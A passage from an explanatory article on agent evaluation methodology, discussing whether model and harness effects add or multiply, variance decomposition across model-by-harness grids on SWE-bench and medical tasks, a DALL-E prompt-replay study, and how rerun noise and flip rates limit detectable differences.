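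In this case the evaluator can reject the formula "score = capability × quality of use" without the fourth run, as long as neither factor can exceed 1. To raise the old model from 60% to 90%, the new use must be 1.5 times as good as the old, so the quality of the old use was at most two thirds. The old model's capability must then have been at least 0.9. The new model is a third better, so its capability would have to be at least 1.2, which is above the limit.

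The effects on the failure rate can still multiply. The new model halves failures, from 40% to 20%, and the new use cuts them to a quarter, from 40% to 10%. If these factors multiply, failures fall to 5% and the score rises to 95%. People who say that model and use multiply rarely say whether they mean successes or failures, but the predictions differ. In the original example, multiplying the effects on failures predicts a joint score of 47.5%, well below the actual 60%.

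Part of the trouble is that a score measures ability only indirectly. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates this with memory. Two influences can have additive effects on a person's memory strength and still seem to interact in the share of words she recalls, because recall doesn't rise in a straight line with strength. The same could be true of a benchmark. Suppose each change always adds the same amount of log-odds. If a hard benchmark's score is 1% with neither change, and 2% and 3% with one change each, the joint score would be 5.9%, close to the 6% that multiplication predicts and more than the 4% that addition predicts. On the easy benchmark it would be 96%, or 14 points less than addition predicts. An evaluator who worked in percentage points would conclude that model and use reinforce each other on hard tasks and interfere on easy ones, though the underlying effects would be the same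 on both.

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes the effects add. With only four scores, such a scale always exists if each change helps in both settings. In the original example, we can stretch the distance between 20% and 30% until it equals the distance between 40% and 60%. One table in which the ratios multiply exactly is therefore weak evidence that the effects multiply in general. A general law would have to hold for other models and other kinds of use on the same scale.

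No scale can remove a reversal, in which a change helps in one setting and hurts in another. In Berrington de González and Cox's example, a hormone therapy was linked to a higher risk of one cancer in women of normal weight and a lower risk in obese women. In Rudyk and colleagues' tests, the step-by-step instruction helped Mistral-7B and hurt Mistral-Large, which would be another reversal if a repetition confirmed it. Berrington de González and Cox caution against counting only reversals as real interactions, because that would ignore many that matter in practice.

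### Choosing a scale

Whether the effects of models and harnesses multiply depends on the scale used to measure performance as well as on the models and harnesses themselves, so anyone who claims that they do should name the scale and have a reason for choosing it. The best reason is usually how they plan to use the answer.

Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer in which the choice between adding and multiplying effects made a large difference. Compared with people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, smokers had 21.7 times the risk, people exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times, and people with both had 43.1 times. Multiplying the separate effects predicts a factor of about 221, and adding them predicts 30.9. The data therefore show a strong negative interaction on the multiplicative scale but no significant interaction on the additive one. The researchers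 used the additive scale because they wanted to know whether workers exposed to asbestos needed a special program to help them stop smoking, which depends on how many cancers the program would prevent. The data did not suggest that a special program was necessary.

Measuring gains in percentage points suits a buyer for the same reason. If each bug fixed saves her an hour, then fixing 10 more bugs in every 100 saves her 10 hours, whatever the starting score.

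Ratios make sense when a task has stages that must all succeed. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses a score defined as the share of a model's answers that a program can read, multiplied by the quality of the readable ones. Doubling the share of readable answers doubles the score if their quality stays the same. A bug fix might work similarly if the harness has to find the right file before the model can write the correct code. *Annual Research Review* recommends the multiplicative scale for this kind of mechanism, in which one factor acts on what another has produced.

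Log-odds are useful when scores are near 0% or 100%, or for comparing gains on easy and hard benchmarks. They are harder to explain to a buyer, and they can't be computed at exactly 0% or 100%, where the odds are zero or infinite. When scores are below about 10%, log-odds give nearly the same answer as ratios. A less familiar scale might remove an interaction completely, but Berrington de González and Cox consider using it a mistake if nobody can interpret the result.

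An evaluator should choose the scale before she sees the scores, and publish all four scores so that others can redo the calculation. She also needs more tasks than she might expect, because the interaction is a difference between two differences and so includes the random error of all four runs. With 100 independent tasks in each run of the original example, the standard error of the interaction would be about 9 points, nearly as large as the interaction itself. Walter and Belo note that medical trials with this design are often too small to detect interactions.

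### An experiment with image prompts

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) filled in all four cells of such a table for two image models, using prompts written by ordinary people. They wanted to know how much of the gain from a better model depends on users changing their prompts.

In December 2023, Jahani and colleagues recruited 2,059 people online and kept 1,893 of them, with 18,560 prompts, after excluding those who didn't complete the task properly. They randomly assigned participants to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt out of their view. Participants weren't told which model they had. Random assignment made the groups comparable, whereas if participants had picked their own model, better prompt writers might have chosen the better one. Each participant saw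 one of 15 target images and had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts to reproduce it. Everyone earned $4 for finishing, and the top fifth earned $8 more.

To score a prompt, Jahani and colleagues generated ten images from it and used CLIP to measure how closely each matched the target. CLIP is a network that converts images into lists of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. Participants with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher, or 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer, with about the same proportion of descriptive words. The gain therefore reflects both a better model and different prompts.

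Jahani and colleagues separated the two by replaying the prompts. They ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, and the prompts written for DALL-E 3 on DALL-E 2. Because several weeks had passed and the models might have changed in the meantime, they also generated new images for the original pairings. Measured from the old model with its own prompts, the gains were:

| | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
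| --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 | 0.0164 |

The paper splits the gain by changing the model first and then the prompts. Moving to DALL-E 3 with the old prompts added 0.0084, or 51% of the total. Then moving to the new prompts added 0.0079, or 48%. (The shares don't add to exactly 100% because they come from separate regressions.) This split gives the paper its headline finding, that adapted prompts account for about half of the gain from the upgrade.

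Changing the prompts first gives a very different split. On DALL-E 2, the prompts written for DALL-E 3 added only 0.0020, or 12% of the total gain, which would leave 88% for the model. Averaging the two orders gives the model about 70% and the prompts about 30%. The interaction is roughly 0.006, more than a third of the total gain.

The model-first order is reasonable for the question Jahani and colleagues were asking, which was about organizations that upgrade their models. Such an organization loses about half of the benefit on this task if it keeps its old prompts. But a company that improves its prompts and skips the upgrade would get at most about an eighth of the benefit by this estimate, rather than half, and the effect of the new prompts on the old model was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

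That small effect is uncertain. Its p-value of 0.56 implies a 95% interval of very roughly −0.005 to 0.009, which includes the 0.0079 that the same prompts added on DALL-E 3. Because the same prompts ran on both models, a direct test of the difference could be more precise than a comparison with this interval. Jahani and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that richer prompts help only when the model can act on the extra detail. That seems plausible, but the size of the interaction is less certain than the overall gain.

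The experiment cannot establish whether model and prompts multiply. The similarity measure has no natural zero that would give ratios a clear meaning, so the interaction is in differences only. Multiplication does appear in the theory behind the experiment, where Jahani and colleagues write quality as

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is her effort. The three multiply inside the exponent, but quality can never exceed 1. In this formula, a better model makes extra effort more valuable until quality reaches about 63% of its maximum, and less valuable after that. Jahani and colleagues present the formula as an illustration and acknowledge that its predictions depend on whether capacity and skill multiply or add.

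They repeated the experiment in the summer of 2025 with a more open-ended task, in which 1,857 participants designed a logo from a short description. The better model now accounted for 92.7% of the gain and adapted prompts for 7.2%, again counting the model change first. The new prompts made no detectable difference on either model, so reversing the order barely changes these shares. The two experiments used different measures, so their shares are not strictly comparable. For the logos, GPT-4.1 nano compared nearly 21 million pairs of images, after human judges had often disagreed about which logo was better.

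The automatic rewriting reduced the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58% when participants were trying to copy an image, apparently because GPT-4 added details that the target did not contain. It made no significant difference for the logos. GPT-4 also did some rewriting in the condition that was supposed to leave prompts unchanged, because Jahani and colleagues could only instruct it not to change them. The effect they attribute to DALL-E 3 may therefore include a small effect from GPT-4's rewriting, which would count as use under the definitions here.

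The "about half" finding does not generalize far. It describes one upgrade between two image models that are now old, in an interface with no memory of earlier prompts, and it did not hold for a different image task in the same paper. A coding agent reads files, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes, and these experiments don't show how much of its gain would come from a better harness. The replay method is easier to apply to other systems. A team that has saved its old prompts and harness can run them on the new model, and can run the new ones on the old model for as long as the vendor offers that model.

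## Crossing several models with several harnesses

Four runs are enough to judge one upgrade, but a buyer considering five models and five harnesses has 25 combinations to choose from, and comparing four of them may reveal little about the other 21. Researchers deal with this by running a full grid, testing every model under every harness on the same tasks, preferably more than once. They can then work out how much of the variation in scores comes from the model, the harness, the particular pairing, and chance.

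### Splitting up the variation

Wang and colleagues, who ran such a grid on medical tasks, write each score as the sum of five parts:

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

- μ is the average of all the scores in the grid.
- α is the model effect: the model's average across all harnesses, minus μ.
- β is the harness effect: the harness's average across all models, minus μ.
- γ is the interaction: the pair's average score, minus the μ + α + β that its model and harness predict.
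- ε is the run-to-run error: the distance of a single run from its pair's average.

The effects of each kind sum to zero over the grid, so adding them up would be useless. Statisticians square them first. For every score in the grid they take the square of its model effect, and the total of these squares is the model's sum of squares, SS_M. The harness, the interaction and the error each get a sum of squares in the same way. If every pair has the same number of runs, the four sums add up exactly to the sum of (y − μ)² over all the scores:

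SS_T = SS_M + SS_H + SS_MH + SS_E

Dividing each sum by SS_T gives that part's share of the variation.

Squaring makes the shares easy to misread. If one factor moves scores twice as far as another, its sum of squares is four times as large, so the two would split their combined share 80% to 20%. Shares also have no units, so a harness share of 50% could mean that a bad harness lowers scores by one point or by thirty. The interaction here is measured in points, so changing the scale can shrink or enlarge it, as in a two-by-two table.

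### Three near-equal models under three harnesses

The grid in which the harness matters most comes from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper. Its Binding Constraint Thesis is that on long tasks, scores among comparable frontier models often vary at least as much across harnesses as across models.

The paper supports its thesis by treating an agent as a control system, in which the harness supplies all of the model's input and memory. If a command fails, the harness determines whether the model receives the error. The paper concludes that the response to an error depends on the harness and doesn't improve with a better model. That seems too strong, since a clear error message only helps if the model can work out how to respond. The argument explains how a harness could matter a great deal, but finding out whether it matters more than the model requires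 measurement.

For the measurement, the researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects on GitHub. An agent edits the project's code, and automatic tests determine whether it has fixed the problem. The researchers drew 100 of these tasks, with roughly the same mix of easy and hard ones as the full set, and allowed each agent 50 steps per task. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 under three versions of a harness:

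- The minimal version keeps the whole history in the context and doesn't retry a failed tool call.
- The improved version summarizes old steps, brings back the relevant ones, shortens the tool descriptions and retries.
- The full version adds a check by the model after every step, a monitor for repeated actions, and the ability to go back to an earlier state.

These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

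| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Harness's average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Replacing the minimal harness with the full one adds 13 points to GLM-5.1's score and 8.5 to the score of each of the other models. Changing the model under a fixed harness changes the score by at most 5 points.

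For example, for GLM-5.1 under the full harness, the overall average (58.11), the model effect (+0.06) and the harness effect (+5.06) together predict a score of 63.22. The actual score was 65.5, so the interaction is about 2.3 points. GLM-5.1 benefits more from the full harness than the other two models do.

Over the nine cells, the squared harness effects add up to 150, the squared model effects to 5 and the squared leftovers to 16. The harness therefore accounts for about 88% of the variation, the model for 3%, and interaction and noise together for 9%.

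Because the paper reports each run's score as well as the two-run averages, interaction can be separated from noise. The two runs of a pair never differed by more than one task in 100, and run-to-run error makes up only about 1% of the variation across all 18 scores. Nearly all of the 9% is therefore interaction, at least on these 100 tasks. A different sample of tasks could shift the scores by much more than a repeat run did.

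The paper also counts how often two models change places when the harness changes. This happened in six of nine comparisons, the most possible with three models and three harnesses. But some of the margins behind that count are so small that almost anything would reverse the order. GLM-5.1 leads Kimi K2.6 by half a point under the minimal harness, and in the first of the two runs they tied.

### What the ratio of 7.8 compares

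The best-known number from this grid is 7.8, the ratio of the average variance across harnesses to the average variance across models. The variance of each model's three scores across harnesses, called HV, is 29.56, 12.17 and 13.72 for the three models, which averages 18.48. The variance across models for each harness, called MV, averages 2.37.

Variances are in squared points, so the ratio of 7.8 overstates how much more the harness matters than the model. Its square root, about 2.8, is the ratio between typical distances in points, which is still large.

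The two averages also overlap. Wang and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Hold one model fixed, and look at how far its score under a given harness lies from its own average. That distance is β + γ, the harness effect plus the interaction, and its square is

(β + γ)² = β² + 2βγ + γ²

Average this over the whole grid. The middle term disappears, because each harness's interactions sum to zero across the models. The same steps work with model and harness exchanged, so with N scores in the grid,

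average HV = (SS_H + SS_MH) / N

average MV = (SS_M + SS_MH) / N

HV and MV both include the interaction between model and harness, which comes to 1.81 in the SWE-bench grid. The average HV of 18.48 is 16.67 from the harness plus 1.81 from the interaction. The average MV of 2.37 is 0.56 from the model plus the same 1.81, so about three quarters of it is variation in how well models suit particular harnesses. With the interaction left out of both, the ratio of HV to MV is about 30.

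So the 7.8 understates how far the harness effects exceeded the model effects in this grid. Adding the same amount to the numerator and denominator pulls a ratio toward 1, though it can't change which is larger. Comparing SS_H with SS_M is therefore enough to tell whether HV exceeds MV. But two grids with the same model and harness effects can produce very different ratios if their interactions differ, so the ratio is a poor way to compare studies.

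The harness's share also depends on how the interaction between model and harness is counted. In one passage, the thesis of *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* is that the harness and the interaction together outweigh the model, which assigns the whole interaction to the harness. It could equally be assigned to the model, since the interaction depends on both. In this grid the choice hardly matters, because the harness's share is 88% without the interaction and 97% with it. In Wang and colleagues' results, including the interaction doubles the harness's share.

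The paper also recommends partial eta-squared, defined as SS_MH / (SS_MH + SS_E), which is about 0.92 for the run-level scores. This means that the interaction is large compared with the run-to-run error. It is easy to misread 0.92 as the interaction's share of the total variation, which is only about 9%.

### Five open models on medical tasks

Wang and colleagues used the same method and got nearly the opposite result. They tested five open-weight models, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in five harnesses that people use in practice: OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code. The 107 tasks are divided among four environments. In MedTool, an agent works out clinical scores from a patient's record. In MedMemory, it finds one fact in a history of 70 to 100 consultations. In MedPlanning, it does longer jobs with clinical data, such as finding every trial a patient could join. In MedWeb,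 it handles referrals and insurance denials in a browser. Each model attempted every task three times in each harness, for 8,025 attempts.

| | MedTool | MedMemory | MedPlanning | MedWeb | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 73% | 47% | 36% | 73% | 58% |
| Harness | 5% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Interaction | 10% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| Run-to-run error | 12% | 13% | 40% | 8% | 18% |

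On average, the model accounts for more than twice as much of the variation as the harness and the interaction together. The ratio of HV to MV ranges from 0.18 on MedTool to 0.64 on MedMemory, compared with 7.8 in the SWE-bench grid.

The interaction's share includes some noise. Each pair's average comes from only three runs, so chance alone will make some pairs look well or badly matched. A five-by-five grid has 16 independent interaction terms and, with three runs per pair, 50 independent error terms. If there were no real interaction and the error were about the same for every pair, SS_MH would be roughly 16/50, or a third, of SS_E. On MedPlanning that would give an interaction share of about 13%. The measured share is 14%, so there is little sign that any pair was unusually well or badly matched. Averaged over the four environments, noise would account for about 6 of the interaction's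 12 percentage points.

A second experiment in the same study shows the real part of the interaction more clearly. Wang and colleagues built a simple harness with components they could switch off one at a time. One component lets the model keep a written plan, which the harness displays every turn. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on the browser tasks fell from 18% to almost nothing, and the model gave up after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did equally well on those tasks with or without the plan. A harness with a planning tool would therefore look much better in a grid that included GPT-OSS-120B, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used 24 browser tasks and three runs.

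In the study's MedTool and MedMemory environments, harnesses differed mostly in how often the agent delivered an answer. In nine of ten cases (five models in each environment), the gap between harnesses was larger in answer rate than in score on the questions that every harness answered. Scores on those shared questions usually differed by only 2 to 6 points, while answer rates differed by as much as 54. For these tasks, choosing a harness largely means finding one that finishes within the one-hour limit.

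No harness was best everywhere. Hermes led on MedTool with three of the models, but Claude Code led with GPT-OSS-120B and Codex with Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B. Most of the leads may be luck, because the top harness's advantage over the runner-up was statistically distinguishable from zero in only two of the 20 combinations of model and environment.

### The shares belong to the line-up

The harness accounts for 88% of the variation in one grid and 12% in the other. Differences in tasks and harnesses probably explain part of this gap, and the first grid includes a deliberately minimal harness. But the main reason is the choice of models. The researchers picked the three models in the SWE-bench grid because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were so close (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6 in April 2026). When models have nearly equal scores, differences between them will almost certainly account for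 little of the variation in a grid.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* excludes cases in which one model is far more capable than the rest, and doesn't claim that the ratio of 7.8 is universal. The models Wang and colleagues tested were much less alike. For instance, Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B scored near zero on MedPlanning and MedWeb under every harness, which adds to the variation between models.

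Restricting the thesis to comparable models makes it hard to refute, because a defender can answer any grid with a large model share by saying that its models weren't comparable. The thesis still makes a real claim, since the harnesses could have been similar too, and then neither would have mattered much. The paper admits that it has no formal test of comparability, and that the leaderboard scores it relied on themselves depend on harnesses. A fairer test would set a limit in advance, say 3 points between the best and worst model under one common harness on other tasks, and include every model within it.

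In Wang and colleagues' data, the choice of models can change whether the model or the harness matters more. On MedMemory, the ratio of HV to MV is 0.64 across all five models, so the model matters more. Across the three models in their main results table, the ratio is 1.45, so the harness matters more, even though the tasks and harnesses are the same.

A larger grid makes it possible to watch this happen in steps. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models under seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, once per task. An agent earns partial credit for each part of the work it completes, and nothing if it breaks a safety rule. The 70 published averages give these shares, rounded to whole percentages:

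| Line-up | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten models, seven harnesses | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Without those two and GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 33% | 56% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B and the Nanobot harness | 44% | 5% | 51% |

Removing three models from the grid one at a time changes the model's share from 51% to 71%, then to 31%, then to 10%. The first, Qwen3.8-27B, scored between 58 and 65 under five of the harnesses but only 26 under Goose and 34 under Nanobot, and those two low scores make up much of the interaction in the full grid. The second, Gemma-4-31B, was weaker than the rest under every harness, so removing it takes away much of the difference between models. The third, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the strongest. The remaining seven models have averages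 within 2 points of each other, and the harness has a larger share than the model.

The last row shows that the range of harnesses matters just as much. Nanobot had by far the lowest average of the seven harnesses, and removing it from the grid of eight models cuts the harness's share from 28% to 5%. Testing only good harnesses could therefore make it seem that harnesses barely matter.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) crossed seven harnesses with three models on 350 real GitHub problems, with three runs per pair. Averaged across the harnesses, GLM 5.1 scored 69%, Qwen 3.6-flash 54% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 77%. The gap between the highest and lowest averages was almost 24 points for models and 15 for harnesses. In the published averages, the model accounts for 77% of the variation in scores, the harness for 18%, and interaction and noise for 5%. GLM 5.1 is also in the SWE-bench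 grid, alongside two models of about the same strength.

Even this harness share depends largely on one design. The two lowest-scoring of the seven harnesses are GenericAgent and Meta-Harness, an automatically rewritten version of GenericAgent. Meta-Harness had an unfair advantage because the rewriting used feedback from the same tasks as the final test. Without these two, the harness's share falls to about 6% and the model's rises above 90%.

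Other comparisons fit this pattern, as far as we know which models and harnesses they included. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) summarizes Exgentic, a study by Bandel and colleagues that compared five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. Among the closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of design, although the design still made a difference for a given model.

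*BC-Bench* (2026) compares some configurations that differ only in the model or only in the harness, though it doesn't test every model with every harness. Its tasks include fixing bugs in a specialized language for business software, and each configuration attempted the same 101 tasks five times. Switching between Claude Code and GitHub Copilot made no statistically significant difference in either of two comparisons. Changing the model made a significant difference in both of the comparisons that tested it. Both harnesses are polished commercial products, so the results cover a narrow range of harnesses, and the choice between these two may still have had an effect that the tests didn't detect.

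*How good is your harness?* finds a near-tie between model and harness using a different measure, the gain from picking the best of each. That gain depends on how good the best options are, whereas variance also depends on how bad the worst ones are. A very bad harness that nobody would install can greatly increase the harness's share of the variance without changing which harness is best.

Comparing only the models at the top of a leaderboard narrows the range of scores, even if no one intends it. One piece of evidence for the Binding Constraint Thesis is that six leading models span only 4.9 points on SWE-bench Pro, another set of coding tasks, when they all use the same standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gains 9.5 points there by moving from that scaffold to Claude Code. But the top entries in any ranking have similar scores. The comparison is useful for choosing among those six models,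 but it can't establish that, in general, harnesses matter more than models.

### Whether a large interaction is worth anything

Matching each model with its own harness barely changed the average score, even though the interaction share was 38% in the full grid of ten models. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then compared this on other tasks with giving every model the same harness. The average scores differed by no more than 0.14 points in either direction. Much of the interaction came from pairs that failed badly, and a single harness that works reasonably well with every model also avoids those pairs.

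Matching did help on a stricter measure, raising the share of tasks on which the agent completed every part of the work by about 2.5 to 2.7 points. Agents often complete most of a task, so the average score can hide differences in how often they finish. GLM-5.3's average score varied by 8.5 points across the harnesses, while its rate of complete success varied by 13.5. A report of how much the model and the harness each contribute should therefore name the outcome measured as well as the models and harnesses, because the same runs can produce different shares for partial and complete success.

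A harness that suits a model on one kind of task may not suit it on another. *When Agents Fail* crossed four harnesses with up to four models and recorded how often a run ended normally with output the evaluator could score, whether right or wrong. It then compared each pair's rate with the rate predicted from the model's average and the harness's average. Some pairs had a higher rate than predicted on one benchmark and a lower rate than predicted on another. A buyer who reads that a harness suits a certain model should check that the tasks tested were similar to hers.

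### Choosing the range to fit the decision

Since the shares describe a line-up, the line-up should consist of the options that someone is really deciding between.

| Decision | Models to include | Harnesses to include | Result to look at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buying an agent | Those the buyer can afford and would accept | Those she could install | The best pair, and the points she loses with each cheaper one |
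| Rebuilding a harness | The current model and its likely successor | The current harness and the planned one | The gain in points with each model |
| Testing for a dangerous ability | The model under test | As many good ones as the budget allows | The highest score, with some allowance for luck |
| Explaining progress over several years | Models from each period | Harnesses from the same periods | The gain with the changes made in each order |

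These decisions usually depend on a difference in points between particular cells, and the share of the variance isn't the main result for any of them. The share is useful for summarizing a large grid in a few numbers, and for noticing that the harness deserves more attention than it has been getting. The safety evaluator doesn't even need an average. In Yao and colleagues' results, Kimi-K3 scored 28 under Codex and 73 under OpenClaw on 26 tasks with images and other media. An evaluator who had tried only Codex would have badly underestimated the model, whatever share of the variance the harness had across the other models.

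For any grid, the evaluator should choose the models and harnesses before seeing the scores, and briefly explain the choice. If she wants comparable models, she should pick them using other tasks, because picking models that tied on the test itself guarantees a model share near zero. She should also check for closely related models, since the formula gives every model the same weight. Three of Yao and colleagues' ten models are versions of GPT-5.6, and each counts as much as the only Kimi model. If a company does most of its work in one harness, the scores under that harness matter more to it than any average over seven harnesses.

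It also helps to repeat the calculation with each model and each harness left out in turn, which takes minutes because it needs no new runs. If one omission reverses the result, as it nearly does in several of these grids, the evaluator should report both versions and say what was unusual about the omitted model or harness. A pair whose performance collapses, like Qwen3.8-27B under Goose, should be reported on a separate line. The collapse matters to anyone who was about to use that pair, but a buyer who has seen it will choose something else, so she needs a comparison of the remaining pairs.

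Extending a result to models and harnesses outside the grid is harder, because the formula treats those in the grid as the whole population. If the harnesses are meant to be a sample from a larger population, the right tool is a mixed-effects model, which uses the tested harnesses to estimate how much harnesses vary in general. Three harnesses are a very small sample for this, especially if they are all versions of the same one.

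Even within one grid, whether changing the model or the harness helps more depends on the starting pair. Suppose the programmer with the tax bug runs Qwen 3.6-flash under nanobot, a pair that solves 52.5% of the problems in Zheng and colleagues' results. Switching to Hermes, the best harness with every model in the grid, would add 10.3 points, while keeping nanobot and switching to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would add 27.1. If she runs GLM 5.1 under GenericAgent instead, she starts at 62.9%. Switching to Hermes would then add 10.2 points and switching to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash only 8.6, so she would do slightly better by changing her harness first, even though the model accounts for 77% of the variation in this grid.

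## Telling a real effect from noise and faulty setup

An agent's score varies a little each time it takes the same test, even with the same model and harness. If a new harness scores 3 points higher than the old one, the evaluator needs to know how much the old one's score would have changed anyway. She can find out by rerunning the same model in the old harness on the same tasks. She needs separate checks to find a faulty setup, because a harness that is badly connected to a benchmark will do badly on every rerun.

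### Why identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two scaffolds, each at two temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is). They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. For instance, Qwen3-32B in one scaffold solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks.

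Setting the temperature to 0 didn't stop runs from differing. In theory the model then always picks the most likely token, but rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how the server batches requests, and one different token can change everything after it. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then began a sentence with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

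Most of this variation comes from borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration five times on 32 test cases. The configuration passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not in others.

This makes the noise easy to estimate from a single rerun. If the chance of success on a task is p, two runs will disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). The average of this over all the tasks is the flip rate f, the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. With N independent tasks,

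standard deviation of one run's score = √(f / 2N)

standard deviation of the difference between two runs = √(f / N)

With 45 tasks and a flip rate of 13%, the difference between two identical runs has a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. Counting flips is better than subtracting the two totals, because the totals may be equal by chance even when the results of many individual tasks change.

### How to run a rerun

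1. Fix the versions of the model, the harness and the benchmark, and turn off automatic updates. Popular harnesses can have more than two releases a day.
2. Start every attempt from a clean copy of the task, with nothing saved from the earlier run.
3. Alternate between the two harnesses, so that a slow server or a change at the vendor affects both.
4. Rerun both harnesses, because one may be noisier than the other.
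5. Save the outcome of every task, then count the flips between reruns and between harnesses.

The flip rate also tells the evaluator how large a difference she can detect. With k runs of each harness, the smallest difference that she will detect four times in five, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

2.8 × √(f / kN)

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical noise level in their experiments, each agent must run on all 500 tasks twice to detect a 5-point gain, nine times to detect a 2-point gain, and 36 times to detect a 1-point gain.

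This formula covers only the random variation between runs. The tasks are also a sample, and repeating them can't show how a harness will do on others. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses 52 runs of each pairing on a single task, which is a good way to study noise on that task but gives little evidence about other tasks.

### Seven models in three mature harnesses

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses that people already use (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and used reruns to judge the difference between the harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long system prompts, file-editing tools and automatic shortening of the history, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and never shortens the history.

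The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han separated the 45 hardest, which human annotators expected to take an experienced developer at least an hour, from 447 others, of which they could score 445. These are the numbers of hard tasks that each pair solved, with one number per run:

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 11, 10 | 15, 13 |
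| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 21, 23 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 22, 19 | 20, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 23, 24 | 26, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 24, 23 | 21, 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 |

No harness leads consistently. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent led OpenCode by five tasks (11 points) in the first run, but in the second run all three harnesses solved 24 tasks each.

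On these hard tasks, at the median, rerunning flipped 13% of outcomes, changing the harness also flipped 13%, and changing the model flipped 26%. The overlap between the files edited in two attempts followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means both attempts edited exactly the same files, the overlap was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 after changing the harness, and 0.74 after changing the model.

The equal flip rates of 13% make it unlikely that each harness has its own large set of tasks that only it can solve, but they can't rule out a modest general advantage for one harness. Suppose a task has a chance p of success in one harness and q in the other. Changing the harness then flips the outcome with probability p + q − 2pq. Rerunning the task in the same harness flips it with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), averaged over the two harnesses. The difference is (p − q)², so a harness that raised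 every task's chance of success by 10 points would add only 1 point to the flip rate.

For that we need the difference in scores, and the larger task set measures it better. The table gives it in points for the four models that Liu and Han ran there, with 90% intervals:

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
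| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with an interval of −0.9 to 1.2. The harnesses that send the most and the least text at every step were therefore close to tied. But Claude Code was slightly ahead on two models and slightly behind on the other two, so a buyer who has chosen one model can only rule out a difference of more than about 5 points.

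Even a statistically significant difference can lose its significance when runs are averaged. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was significant even after Liu and Han corrected for testing three pairs. Averaged over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

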